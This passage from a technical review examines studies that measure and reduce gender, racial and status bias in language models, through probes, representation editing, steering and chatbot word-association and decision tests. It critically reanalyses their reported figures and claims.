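The scores in the last row are close to chance, so the procedure seems to have destroyed BERT's ability to judge sentences. The procedure is the same kind of repeated removal that Elazar and colleagues used in amnesic probing.

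Parihar and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 for tasks such as predicting occupations from biographies. They report that their version matched or beat ordinary word swapping on downstream bias. But a tie between the two methods doesn't show that either one helped, and BERT's preference for stereotypes had fallen by only about two points before this fine-tuning.

### Measuring how easily a probe finds gender

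In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) worked in the opposite direction from the other experiments in this section. They debiased the data for a task, fine-tuned RoBERTa on it, and examined the effect on the model's vectors.

Their main internal measure is compression. Like the categorical association test, it uses a linear classifier, but it measures how quickly and confidently the classifier learns. Imagine sending someone 1,000 gender labels when they already have the matching vectors. Without a classifier, each label takes one bit, so the message is 1,000 bits long. With a classifier that gives the correct label a probability p, the cost of sending it is

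cost = −log₂ p

This is 1 bit for a coin toss, about 0.15 bits when p is 0.9, and about 3.3 bits when p is 0.1. Training starts with 2% of the labels, which cost one bit each. The resulting classifier encodes the next batch, then learns from that batch too, and so on through the data. If the first 20 labels cost 20 bits and the other 980 cost 0.2 bits each, the total is 216 bits, and

compression = 1,000 / 216 ≈ 4.6

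A higher value means that gender is easier to extract. Unlike Cramér's V, the measure also reflects how confident the classifier is.

For one task, Orgad and colleagues trained RoBERTa to predict people's professions from online biographies, using the original data and three debiased versions. The oversampled version repeats examples until each profession has as many women as men, the subsampled version discards examples until the numbers are equal, and the scrubbed version omits first names and words like "she" and "husband". They measured downstream bias by calculating the absolute difference between the shares of women and men whom the model classified correctly in each profession, then adding up these differences.

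They then froze each model's internal parameters and retrained only its last layer, which turns vectors into predictions, on the original, biased data. The table gives averages over ten or more runs:

| Data for fine-tuning | Compression | Total gap between women and men | Total gap after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 2.39 | 2.48 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 2.15 | 2.59 |
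| Subsampled | 3.57 | 1.60 | 2.16 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 2.02 | 1.99 |

Subsampling reduced the gap most, but gender remained nearly as easy to extract as before. Training the last layer on biased data again undid about 60% of the reduction. The reduction from scrubbing, which had lowered compression most, remained.

The retraining is the best causal evidence in the study. Every version had a new last layer trained in the same way on the same data, so the remaining differences between them must come from their vectors. The final gaps are also in the same order as the compression scores, though not for every measure of bias. When Orgad and colleagues compared how often the model wrongly assigned women and men to a profession, the subsampled version had the largest gap after retraining. The debiased data may also have changed other things about the vectors, so the test doesn't show that gender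 alone caused the effect.

In another experiment, the researchers left pre-trained RoBERTa unchanged and trained only a last layer on top of it. The total gap was 3.09 with the original data and 1.62 with subsampled data, while accuracy rose slightly, from 82.4% to 83.1%. The two systems had identical vectors, so the difference came from the last layer alone, and any internal measure would have given both systems the same score.

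### How close compression is to Cramér's V

In the biography task, the classifier predicts the gender of the person described, which is information about a protected property rather than its association with a stereotyped one. A biography full of "she" and "her" should reveal a woman's gender, and it does so even in an untrained model. RoBERTa with random weights had a compression of 5.61, higher than the 4.12 of the version trained on the original biographies.

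The other task is closer to Dusi's test. In it, RoBERTa had to identify whom a pronoun refers to, and Orgad and colleagues measured bias on WinoBias. Their probe learned to predict each job's stereotypical gender from the vectors of job words in sentences with the pronoun hidden. They added jobs to the training data gradually, so that the probe had to classify jobs it had not seen. Like Gonen and Goldberg's classifier, this probe learns from stereotyped words instead of gendered ones, so it could also pick up another trait that many female-dominated jobs share, such as a connection with caring for people.

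Training on sentences with the genders swapped lowered compression from 1.98 to 1.50 and narrowed the F1 gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences from 6.6 points to 2.3. Across the trained models, compression accounted for 82% of the variation in this gap, compared with 25% for CEAT, the measure based on word vectors from Reddit sentences. In the biography task, CEAT accounted for at most 8% of the variation in any measure of downstream bias.

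The 82% is weaker evidence than it looks because much of the correlation comes from a single contrast between models trained with swapped sentences and models trained without them. Both compression and bias are clearly lower in the first group. The comparison with CEAT was also uneven, since the probe used the same dataset as the downstream test, while CEAT used words about careers and families in unrelated sentences. Orgad and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for the result, and it fits the evidence from correlational studies that it matters whether the two measures test the same stereotype.

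### Balancing a model's answers

Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, returned to debiasing the model first, this time with three small chatbot models. They asked the models questions about money, such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", and compared the probabilities of the answers "women" and "men". On average, Llama 3.1 gave the stereotyped answer 0.78 of the two answers' combined probability and the other answer 0.22, a gap of 0.56.

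Their method, Fairness-Aware Concept Unlearning, retrains the whole model to minimise

loss = −λ₁A + λ₂B + λ₃G + λ₄D

A is the negative log probability of the stereotyped answer, so the minus sign makes that answer less likely. B is the same quantity for the other answer, which becomes more likely. G is the squared difference between the two probabilities, and D measures how far the model drifts from its original behaviour on neutral questions. The λs set the weight of each part. G is essential in some models. Without it, Gemma-2 gave the anti-stereotypical answer 100% of the time, which is as lopsided as always giving the stereotyped one.

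The researchers then fine-tuned each model to make predictions about people from short descriptions that included their sex. One dataset asks whether a person has a job, another (Adult) whether they earn more than $50,000, and the third whether they are a good credit risk. The last three columns show the difference between men and women in the share of favourable predictions, in percentage points:

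| | Internal gap | Employment | Income (Adult) | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 → 0.06 | 5.1 → 4.5 | 30.8 → 30.3 | 5.0 → 11.8 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.61 → 0.09 | 4.7 → 3.9 | 31.3 → 30.3 | 10.7 → 7.8 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.42 → 0.03 | 7.5 → 7.3 | 34.2 → 33.1 | 13.8 → 7.0 |

The internal gap fell by 85% to 93%, but the income gap fell by about a point or less. The effect on equalised odds was somewhat larger, with a fall of 7% to 11% on the income data. This measure compares men and women separately among people who actually earn more than $50,000 and among those who don't, then adds the two differences.

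Across three measures, three datasets and three models, 23 of 27 comparisons improved. Three of the four exceptions were on German Credit, which covers only 1,000 people, and they include Llama's result on equalised odds, which worsened from 0.13 to 0.24. The fourth was a slightly larger difference in accuracy between men and women for Llama on the income data. When the researchers trained a simple classifier on the models' vectors without fine-tuning the models, 24 of 27 comparisons improved, and all three exceptions were for Gemma on German Credit.

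In one passage, Arzaghi and colleagues describe the improvements in the fine-tuned models as significant on all three measures, but their table gives p-values of 0.019 for favourable predictions and equalised odds and 0.089 for accuracy. A one-sided sign test gives these values for eight and seven improvements out of nine comparisons, respectively. A two-sided test would double them to about 0.04 and 0.18. Even the doubled values are probably too low, because the test treats the nine comparisons as independent although they use only three datasets.

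A smaller gap in favourable predictions isn't always fairer. In the employment data, 51% of men and 41% of women had jobs, so a perfect predictor would have a gap of ten points. All three models already had smaller gaps than that before the treatment.

It is also unclear how much the treatment changed the association itself. The models predicted ordinary text about as well as before, but the training targeted the same kind of question used to measure success, so the models may partly have learned how to answer that type of question. On two other bias tests, the gap fell by 31% and 38% in Llama, 25% and 47% in Gemma, and only 5% and 10% in Phi.

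Phi fits a causal explanation poorly because its associations changed least on the other tests, yet its fine-tuned version improved in all nine comparisons. Arzaghi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established a direct relationship between the internal measures and downstream fairness. Training a model for equally long on neutral questions, then fine-tuning it for the same decisions, would show whether the stereotypes mattered or whether any extra training would have produced the same improvement.

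The treatment worked best when the task data was also debiased by swapping genders. With the simple classifier, the employment gap was 5.4 to 7.1 points after the treatment alone, 6.1 to 8.0 points after gender swapping alone, and about 1.5 points in every model after both. This agrees with the evidence from RoBERTa that both the vectors and the layer on top of them contribute to unfair predictions.

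### Removing race and gender in hiring

Karvonen and Marks (2025) report the clearest effect on decisions in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They asked models whether to interview candidates for IT jobs, changing only the names and pronouns on real CVs. Instructions not to discriminate kept the racial gap below 2 percentage points in a simple version of the task. When they added details about the employer, such as Meta's description of its culture, the gap rose to as much as 11 points in the open-weight models.

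Their remedy makes the model treat every candidate as midway between two groups. For race, they first computed the model's average vector for texts with Black names and for texts with White names. They divided each entry of the difference by that entry's standard deviation, which is a simpler relative of whitening, and scaled the result to length 1. If u is this direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups along it, the edited vector is

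v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Suppose one group averages 3 along the direction and the other averages 1, so that b is 2. Vectors at 3.4 and 0.7 would then both move to 2. The program did this for race and gender at every token in every layer. Setting the value to 0 instead, as in amnesic probing, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

After the edit, the gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. The directions came from a separate set of artificial texts, so the method did not depend on these particular CVs. It also worked when Karvonen and Marks removed the names and instead mentioned an association with a historically Black or mostly White college. Because the edit removes information and adds none, this is good evidence that the models were already using race and gender in their decisions before the edit.

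But the edit had other effects, as the results for general knowledge (a test called MMLU) and overall acceptance show:

| | MMLU accuracy | Candidates accepted, realistic task |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to correcting bias, but this can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise in the last row. Raising a disfavoured half of the candidates to the level of the other half increases the average by half the gap. Even if race and gender each had a gap of 12 points, the largest average gap in the study, the two corrections together would add only about 12 points. The edit evidently changed how this model evaluates candidates in general. Repeating the experiment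 with random directions would show how much of the change in each model is a side effect.

The directions in the study represent race and gender themselves, rather than stereotypes about them. The researchers note that an edited model might still associate nurses with caregiving. A model that can't distinguish men from women can't treat them differently, whatever it associates with each, so the experiment doesn't show that a link between gender and computing caused the gap.

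The direction of the gap makes that explanation less likely. Every model that showed a bias favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. A developer who knew only that a model linked computing with men would probably have predicted the opposite. The preference persisted after the researchers deleted Meta's statements about diversity from the prompt, so those statements can't be the whole cause.

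Karvonen and Marks briefly explored whether a model's internals could predict bias before it appeared. They found a suggestive correlation between the number of race and gender features that influenced a model's decision in the simple task and the model's bias in the realistic task. They drew no firm conclusion because they had few models and many ways to run the analysis. They also tried to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail, but the results were inconsistent.

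### Suppressing neurons linked to race

A layer's vectors are partly the work of thousands of neurons. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the token's vector, multiplied by its current activation:

amount added = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, looked for neurons associated with race and ethnicity in Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a linear probe to recognise each group from a model's vectors, then searched the last four layers for neurons whose fixed vectors pointed in the probe's direction. They kept the neurons that raised the probability of words related to the group, such as "Chinese" and "Beijing" for Asian people.

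The models then guessed patients' race from clinical-note sentences that contained only indirect clues, such as the need for an interpreter. Llama labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Qwen made the same mistake 27 times, while Mistral's most common error was labelling White patients as Black, with 16 cases.

Hu and colleagues tested the neurons by making their activations strongly negative. With a factor of 5, activations of 2 and −2 both became −10. Doing this to the neurons tied to explicit labels for the wrongly chosen group corrected all such errors in Qwen, 75% in Mistral and about 80% in Llama. Changing neurons tied to countries and languages had less effect. With a factor of 20, Qwen gave no usable answer in 63% of cases.

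These percentages cover only patients whom the models had originally misclassified. Since there were three possible answers, a model that could no longer answer "Asian" would be right half the time by guessing between the other two. The intervention might also make a model mislabel Asian patients, so the results don't show an improvement in overall accuracy. Because the researchers chose neurons that promote words like "Asian", they may have blocked the wrong answer without changing the reasoning that led to it.

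In Llama, the intervention corrected most of the errors in which White patients were labelled as Asian, but it did so through neurons that can't have been the main cause. During these errors, the neurons tied to explicit Asian labels had an average activation of −0.59, so on average they were already pushing slightly against the wrong answer. The intervention made them push much harder. In Qwen, the corresponding neurons were strongly active during the errors, at 5.85, but they were about as active when the model correctly labelled White patients, at 6.04, so their activity alone doesn't explain the errors either.

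A model can also guess someone's race wrongly without treating them worse. Hu and colleagues did not test whether these neurons affect diagnoses or treatment recommendations, where a racial bias could harm a patient.

### Steering the impression of competence

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for a direction that represents how competent a model takes someone to be. They averaged the model's vectors for sentences like "I've studied this topic in depth for years", did the same for sentences by beginners, and subtracted the second average from the first. If e is the result, steering replaces a vector h with

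h + αe

where α sets the strength and sign of the push. They applied this to 111 CVs for an IT job, each with four names that signalled race and gender. These are the shares of candidates the models chose to hire:

| | Steered towards novice | No steering | Steered towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

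The direction can influence hiring, although steering Gemma-2-9B towards "expert" had no effect. But the steering was strong. For Gemma-2-2B, Fuentes and Mueller selected an α of 5, which adds five times the average difference between expert and novice sentences. Without steering, the candidates this model hired and rejected had very similar average scores along the direction, 35.07 and 34.84.

In Llama, the rejected candidates had slightly higher expertise scores than the hired ones, 0.17 compared with 0.16. If Llama normally based its decisions on this expertise direction, the hired candidates should have had the higher scores. Steering the model towards "novice" still cut hiring by more than half, so steering does affect Llama's decisions, but it is poor evidence of how the model makes them without steering.

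The direction also represents more than competence. Fuentes and Mueller built similar directions for other qualities, such as collaboration and adaptability, and most of them pointed much the same way as the expertise direction. Steering Llama towards collaboration raised hiring to 100%, and steering it away lowered hiring to 85.4%. Steering along the expertise direction also changed how easy answers to work questions were to read. The direction may represent, for example, a generally favourable impression of a person or a formal style of writing.

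This would be a mechanism of discrimination only if race or gender changed the competence score and the score changed the decision. Steering tests only the second step. The paper contradicts itself on the first. The abstract says that gender, race and socioeconomic status influence the model's representation of expertise, and the main text describes differences between racial groups, but the caption to the chart of these scores reports no significant differences by gender or race. For the hiring task, the main text says that the internal signals differ across demographic groups, but the appendix reports no significant differences in scores or hiring rates.

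Most of the differences that stand out are legitimate, such as higher expertise scores for adults than for children. Income is an exception, since it shouldn't affect a judgement of competence when profession and education are the same. But that bias was also visible in the outputs, because the models tended to write simpler answers for people who said they had a low income. The appendix describes some larger gaps for particular occupations and for combinations of race and gender, which might deserve a separate test. The published evidence that these models have a hidden racial or gender bias in judging competence is weak.

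The lack of significant differences isn't strong evidence of fairness either. Gemma-2-2B's hiring rates ranged from 46.8% for Black women to 50.5% for Black men, each with a margin of error of about nine points. These margins assume that each group submitted different CVs, but all four used the same 111. A paired test like the one Karvonen and Marks used, which counts how often a decision changes when only the name does, would therefore be more sensitive.

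## Word association tests and decision audits of chatbots

Outside researchers can't read the vectors of closed chatbots such as GPT-4, so some ask the chatbot to pair words instead, much as psychologists do with volunteers. They then ask it to make decisions about people and check whether the pairings predict the decisions.

### Pairing words on request

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, introduced a word association test that several later studies have adopted. They had observed that GPT-4 looked fair on existing tests. When a question didn't give enough information to tell, for example, which of two people was lazy, the model declined to choose 98% of the time.

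Their prompt lists words in random order and tells the model to write one of two labels after each. In one run the labels were "girl" and "boy" and the words were school subjects. GPT-4 sorted them as follows:

| | Girl | Boy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arts and humanities | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Sciences | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The score adds the two stereotyped shares and subtracts 1:

score = 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 ≈ 0.43

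A score of 1 means that every pairing follows the stereotype, 0 means no association, and −1 means that every pairing reverses it.

The categorical association test produces the same kind of contingency table, and Cramér's V for this one is also 0.43. The two scores can differ when one label gets more words than the other. In another example, Julia gets three of seven wedding words and Ben gets six of seven office words. Bai and colleagues calculate 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29. However, their printed formula divides by the number of words each name received, four for Julia and ten for Ben, which gives 3/4 + 6/10 − 1 = 0.35. V is the square root of the product of these two results, about 0.32.

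The tests have little in common apart from the table. Here the chatbot itself sorts the words, rather than a classifier trained on its vectors, and its instructions don't let it answer "neither". The score therefore measures the chatbot's response to a prompt, not its vectors, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge.

Word association tests of eight chatbots from 2023 and 2024 showed associations on 19 of 21 topics, usually in the stereotyped direction. Associations with race were strongest. In one run, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black". Larger models tended to have higher bias scores. With the first wording of the prompt, the average score was 0.41 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.03 for the smallest Llama 2 model.

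The score depends heavily on the choice of labels. Bai and colleagues report in their supporting information that GPT-4 scored 0.998 with the labels "black" and "white", but −0.003 with surnames meant to signal African Americans and White Americans. Neither figure is a good measure of racial association. "Black" and "white" are also colours long associated with evil and good, which probably raises the first score. The surnames include Johnson and Miller, which are common in both groups, so the second test may hardly have signalled race.

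At least one score looks like an error. For Arab surnames, GPT-4 scored exactly −1 in all 50 runs, while three other versions of the prompt gave scores between 0.12 and 0.21.

### Pairings and vectors in the same model

Bai and colleagues also compared GPT-4's pairings with WEAT scores from two separate OpenAI embedding models. The correlation was 0.36 across individual prompts and 0.72 after averaging by topic. This shows that OpenAI's products share some associations, but not that GPT-4's pairings reflect its own vectors.

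A smaller experiment with Llama 3 8B, whose vectors are public, is more informative. Across topics, the model's pairings correlated with WEAT scores from its last layer at 0.13 in one analysis and 0.30 in another, and neither correlation was significant. For layer 13, the correlation was 0.73. This is probably somewhat inflated because it is the highest of 32 layers, but the other middle layers also had higher correlations than the last. Dusi's test uses only the last layer. If chatbots in general are like this one, a version of the test for them should use the middle layers too.

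### Reasoning before the answer

Many chatbots now write out intermediate steps before they answer. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word association test with and without this reasoning, on 15 topics that had shown consistent bias in the original study. They ran each topic 50 times per model. The average scores were:

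| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The reductions for the OpenAI models and Claude were highly significant, but the changes for Gemini and Llama were not. The Claude comparison is the best evidence because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. For OpenAI, they compared two models, which may differ in other ways. For Llama, they only added an instruction to think step by step.

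Across the models, reasoning reduced the association between race and guilt more than any other, and had practically no effect on the one between skin tone and good or bad words. Apsel and Jones suggest that "light" and "dark" have too many innocent uses for a model to recognise the pairing as a stereotype.

Apsel and Jones then tried words that have nothing to do with social groups. "Cause" is neutral in itself but usually precedes something bad, as in "cause damage", whereas "restore" usually precedes something good. Models tend to pair words like "cause" with unpleasant words and words like "restore" with pleasant ones, and reasoning did not reduce this. So reasoning doesn't seem to weaken associations in general. They think it may lead models to apply values their developers taught them, which cover race and gender but not the word "cause".

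If that is right, the underlying association may remain despite Claude's low score with reasoning. Switching reasoning on lowers the score by more than two-thirds without changing the model's weights. A test of the model's vectors for single words in template sentences would give the same result with reasoning on or off. Apsel and Jones did not test whether reasoning also makes decisions fairer, and they leave open how well these scores correspond to real outcomes.

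### From pairings to decisions

For each topic, Bai and colleagues also wrote a decision task to match the word association test. In one, the model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, then assigns one of them to lead a workshop on weddings and the other to lead one on management. On average, the eight models made the stereotyped choice 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from an unbiased model. They refused to decide in about a fifth of cases, but never refused to pair words.

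To see whether pairings predict decisions, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 do both tasks in a single prompt and fitted a logistic regression to 617 results:

log odds of the stereotyped decision = 0.457 + 0.986 × pairing score

Each extra point on the pairing score multiplies the odds of the stereotyped choice by e^0.986, or about 2.68. Its probability rises from 61% at a score of 0 to 81% at a score of 1. The correlation between the score and the decisions was 0.35 across prompts and 0.65 across topics. WEAT scores from OpenAI's embedding model were also related to the decisions, but more weakly.

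Some agreement between the two tasks was to be expected because they use the same groups and often the same words. Combining them in one prompt adds another problem, because GPT-4 may already have paired "management" with "Ben" by the time it chooses a workshop leader, and it may simply stay consistent with that pairing. Bai and colleagues used a single prompt because replies vary from run to run, and they wanted to match each decision to a pairing from the same run. In the supporting information, they describe the correlation as serving "primarily as a sanity check".

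They also ran the tasks separately, and those results look very different. These are some of GPT-4's scores with the first wording of each test:

| | Pairing score | Stereotyped decisions |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white", good and bad words | 0.998 | 84% |
| Dark and light skin | 0.998 | 46% |
| Disability | 0.997 | 56% |
| Gender and careers | 0.762 | 86% |
| Body weight | 0.406 | 22% |
| African American names | −0.003 | 84% |
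| Asian names | −0.242 | 80% |

Across all 21 topics, the correlation between these two columns is about zero (−0.10, or 0.01 without the doubtful score for Arab names). Part of the reason is that in the four tests of names, the pairings use pleasant and unpleasant words but the decisions are about executive and clerical jobs. Leaving out these four tests raises the correlation to 0.23, which is still far from significant. The link that Bai and colleagues report may therefore depend largely on putting both tasks in one prompt. Running the tasks in separate conversations with the same names and words would show whether it does.

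### Chilean surnames

In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) took the two measurements separately and gave the models much more information. The study uses Chilean surnames because earlier research on more than four million residents of Santiago found that some surnames cluster in wealthy neighbourhoods. It compares ten of these "elite" surnames with ten common ones and ten rare ones. The rare surnames are a control because elite surnames also tend to be rare.

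Abdullah X measured association by having each model divide 100 points among possible levels of university prestige, and among types of secondary school, for a person with a given surname. In a second version, the model could reply that a surname didn't provide enough information.

For the decisions, a program generated 192 profiles of applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each contained four kinds of relevant evidence. The models scored every profile with an elite surname, with a common surname and with no name, and nothing else changed. There were 1,032 prompts per model, including several smaller experiments, which gave 8,256 responses from eight models. In the results below, each gap is the figure for elite surnames minus the figure for common ones:

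| | Status gap, in points | Inferred status from elite surnames when free to decline | Decision gap, in standard deviations | Shown to be within 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 100% | 0.000 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 100% | 0.002 | Yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | 75% | −0.002 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | 0% | −0.049 | No |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | 0% | 0.031 | Yes |
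| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | 0% | −0.021 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 5% | 0.095 | No |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | 0% | −0.034 | No |

The status gap was significant in every model except GPT-5.4 Nano. Elite surnames got significantly more high-status points than rare ones in all eight models, so rarity doesn't explain the association. The second column again shows how much a prompted association depends on the prompt. GPT-5.4 Mini had a gap of about 41 points when it had to answer, but always declined when it was allowed to.

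A non-significant gap isn't evidence of no gap, so Abdullah X chose a margin of 0.10 standard deviations in advance and tested whether each decision gap lay within it. Five models passed. The intervals for the two GPT models were too wide to tell whether they passed, and Llama's gap was close to the margin.

The margin of 0.10 is small but not trivial. If scores follow a bell curve and 10% of applicants with common surnames are above the cut-off, an advantage of 0.10 would put about 12% of those with elite surnames above it. The estimated gaps in the five models that passed were much smaller, at most 0.031.

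Gemini and Claude are the clearest evidence that a model can strongly associate two things when prompted and yet make decisions that hardly depend on that association. Both strongly linked elite surnames with status, even when allowed to decline, but gave almost identical scores to applicants with elite and common surnames.

The correlation across models is much less informative. It was 0.201 (p = 0.633), and with eight models the 95% interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, so the true relationship could be strong in either direction. It was also calculated from raw score points, although the models used very different scales. Using the standardised gaps in the table changes it to −0.19. Most of the decision gaps are close to zero, so there was little variation for the associations to predict. Abdullah X also compared 80 combinations of model and surname pair and found a correlation of 0.065,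 which is more precise but has the same problem.

Names affected one model, Qwen, which scored profiles with any surname lower than profiles without one. The difference was 2.7 points for elite surnames, 3.3 for common ones and 5.8 for rare ones. Abdullah X interprets this as a general sensitivity to names.

The study omitted its planned repeat runs and English version because spending had reached $7.10, above the $6.75 limit for going ahead with them. The results therefore come from one set of prompts about artificial applicants.

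### Whether more evidence explains the difference

Bai and colleagues found stereotyped decisions in most of their tests, while Abdullah X found almost no effect of surnames. A plausible explanation is that the prompts differed in how much relevant evidence they gave. Bai's prompts supply little more than two names or group labels, and the model invents the rest. In one published reply, GPT-4 recommended Daniel for the career workshop because of his "extensive experience in managing a company", which GPT-4 had made up. A stereotype can shape the invented profile, which then makes the decision look reasonable. In the Chilean study, the qualifications were fixed before the model saw the name.

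But Abdullah X never varied the amount of evidence. One version of the prompt kept the evidence and removed the instructions on how to weight each criterion. With that version, no difference between elite and common surnames remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to give a medical appointment to one of two patients, one transgender and one cisgender (not transgender). The first profiles listed only each patient's name, age, sex assigned at birth and gender identity. Most models favoured the cisgender patient for gynaecology and breast care, and several favoured the transgender patient for HIV tests and mental health care. When the researchers added equally urgent symptoms to both profiles, the preferences weakened but did not disappear.

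This directly supports the explanation, because the choice was otherwise the same. It also shows a limit of a general association score. On Bai's word test, the models mostly paired negative words with "transgender", but which patients the decisions favored depended on the type of appointment. A developer who knew only the score couldn't have predicted which patients would lose out in which clinic.

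The form of the question also matters. Bai and colleagues repeated their decision tests with GPT-4, asking for a yes-or-no answer about one person at a time. In the tests of names, it then approved the higher-status job every time, for every group. The preference disappeared even though the prompts contained no more evidence than before, perhaps partly because approving one person did not require rejecting another. Abdullah X's models also judged one applicant at a time, and this alone might account for much of the difference between the studies. Those models were also about two years newer.

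Giving a model plenty of evidence about people doesn't guarantee that it will treat them equally. The models that Karvonen and Marks tested read real CVs and still showed racial gaps. More relevant evidence probably helps, but the published studies can't separate its effect from the effect of how the question is asked. Separating the two would take an experiment that gives the same models the same names with varying amounts of evidence, and asks them both to choose between two people and to score each person separately.

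### Job adverts and WEAT scores from other models

In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) changed the job advert as well as the candidate. Twenty adverts used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and twenty used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". Six small open-weight models rated how strongly they would recommend each job to a man or a woman with identical qualifications, on a scale from 1 to 10:

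| | Competitive adverts | Collaborative adverts |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 6.72 | 7.53 |
| Men | 6.85 | 7.11 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi conclude that competitive wording lowers women's scores, because the difference between adverts was significant for women and not for men. But they don't report a test of whether the difference was larger for women than for men. Women scored only 0.13 points lower than men for competitive jobs and 0.42 points higher for collaborative ones, so most of the pattern is an advantage for women in collaborative jobs.

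The results for race also need careful interpretation. Every group scored lower with adverts that stressed "seamless cultural fit" than with adverts that stressed equal opportunity. The drop was largest for Black candidates, whose average fell from 8.45 to 6.25. White candidates still had the lowest average with both kinds of advert, at 7.16 for equal opportunity and 6.16 for cultural fit.

The researchers ran WEAT on the adverts to look for the same gender stereotype in vectors. Competitive adverts were closer to male words such as "he" and "son", with large effect sizes of 1.01 to 1.45. But these vectors came from two separate embedding models, not from the six models that rated the candidates. Kitahara and Yamaguchi rightly call this indirect evidence. It shows that the stereotype exists in related systems, but it can't show that the chatbots' own vectors contain it or that it affected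 their ratings.

Another of their results weakens even the indirect support. For one of the embedding models, the WEAT association was at least as strong in the job titles alone (1.42) as in the full descriptions (1.01). But when the chatbots were given only the titles, their ratings showed no significant difference between the two kinds of job for women or men. When they were given the full descriptions without titles, there was a significant difference for women. All six chatbots have public weights, so the researchers could have taken the WEAT scores from the same models that made the recommendations.
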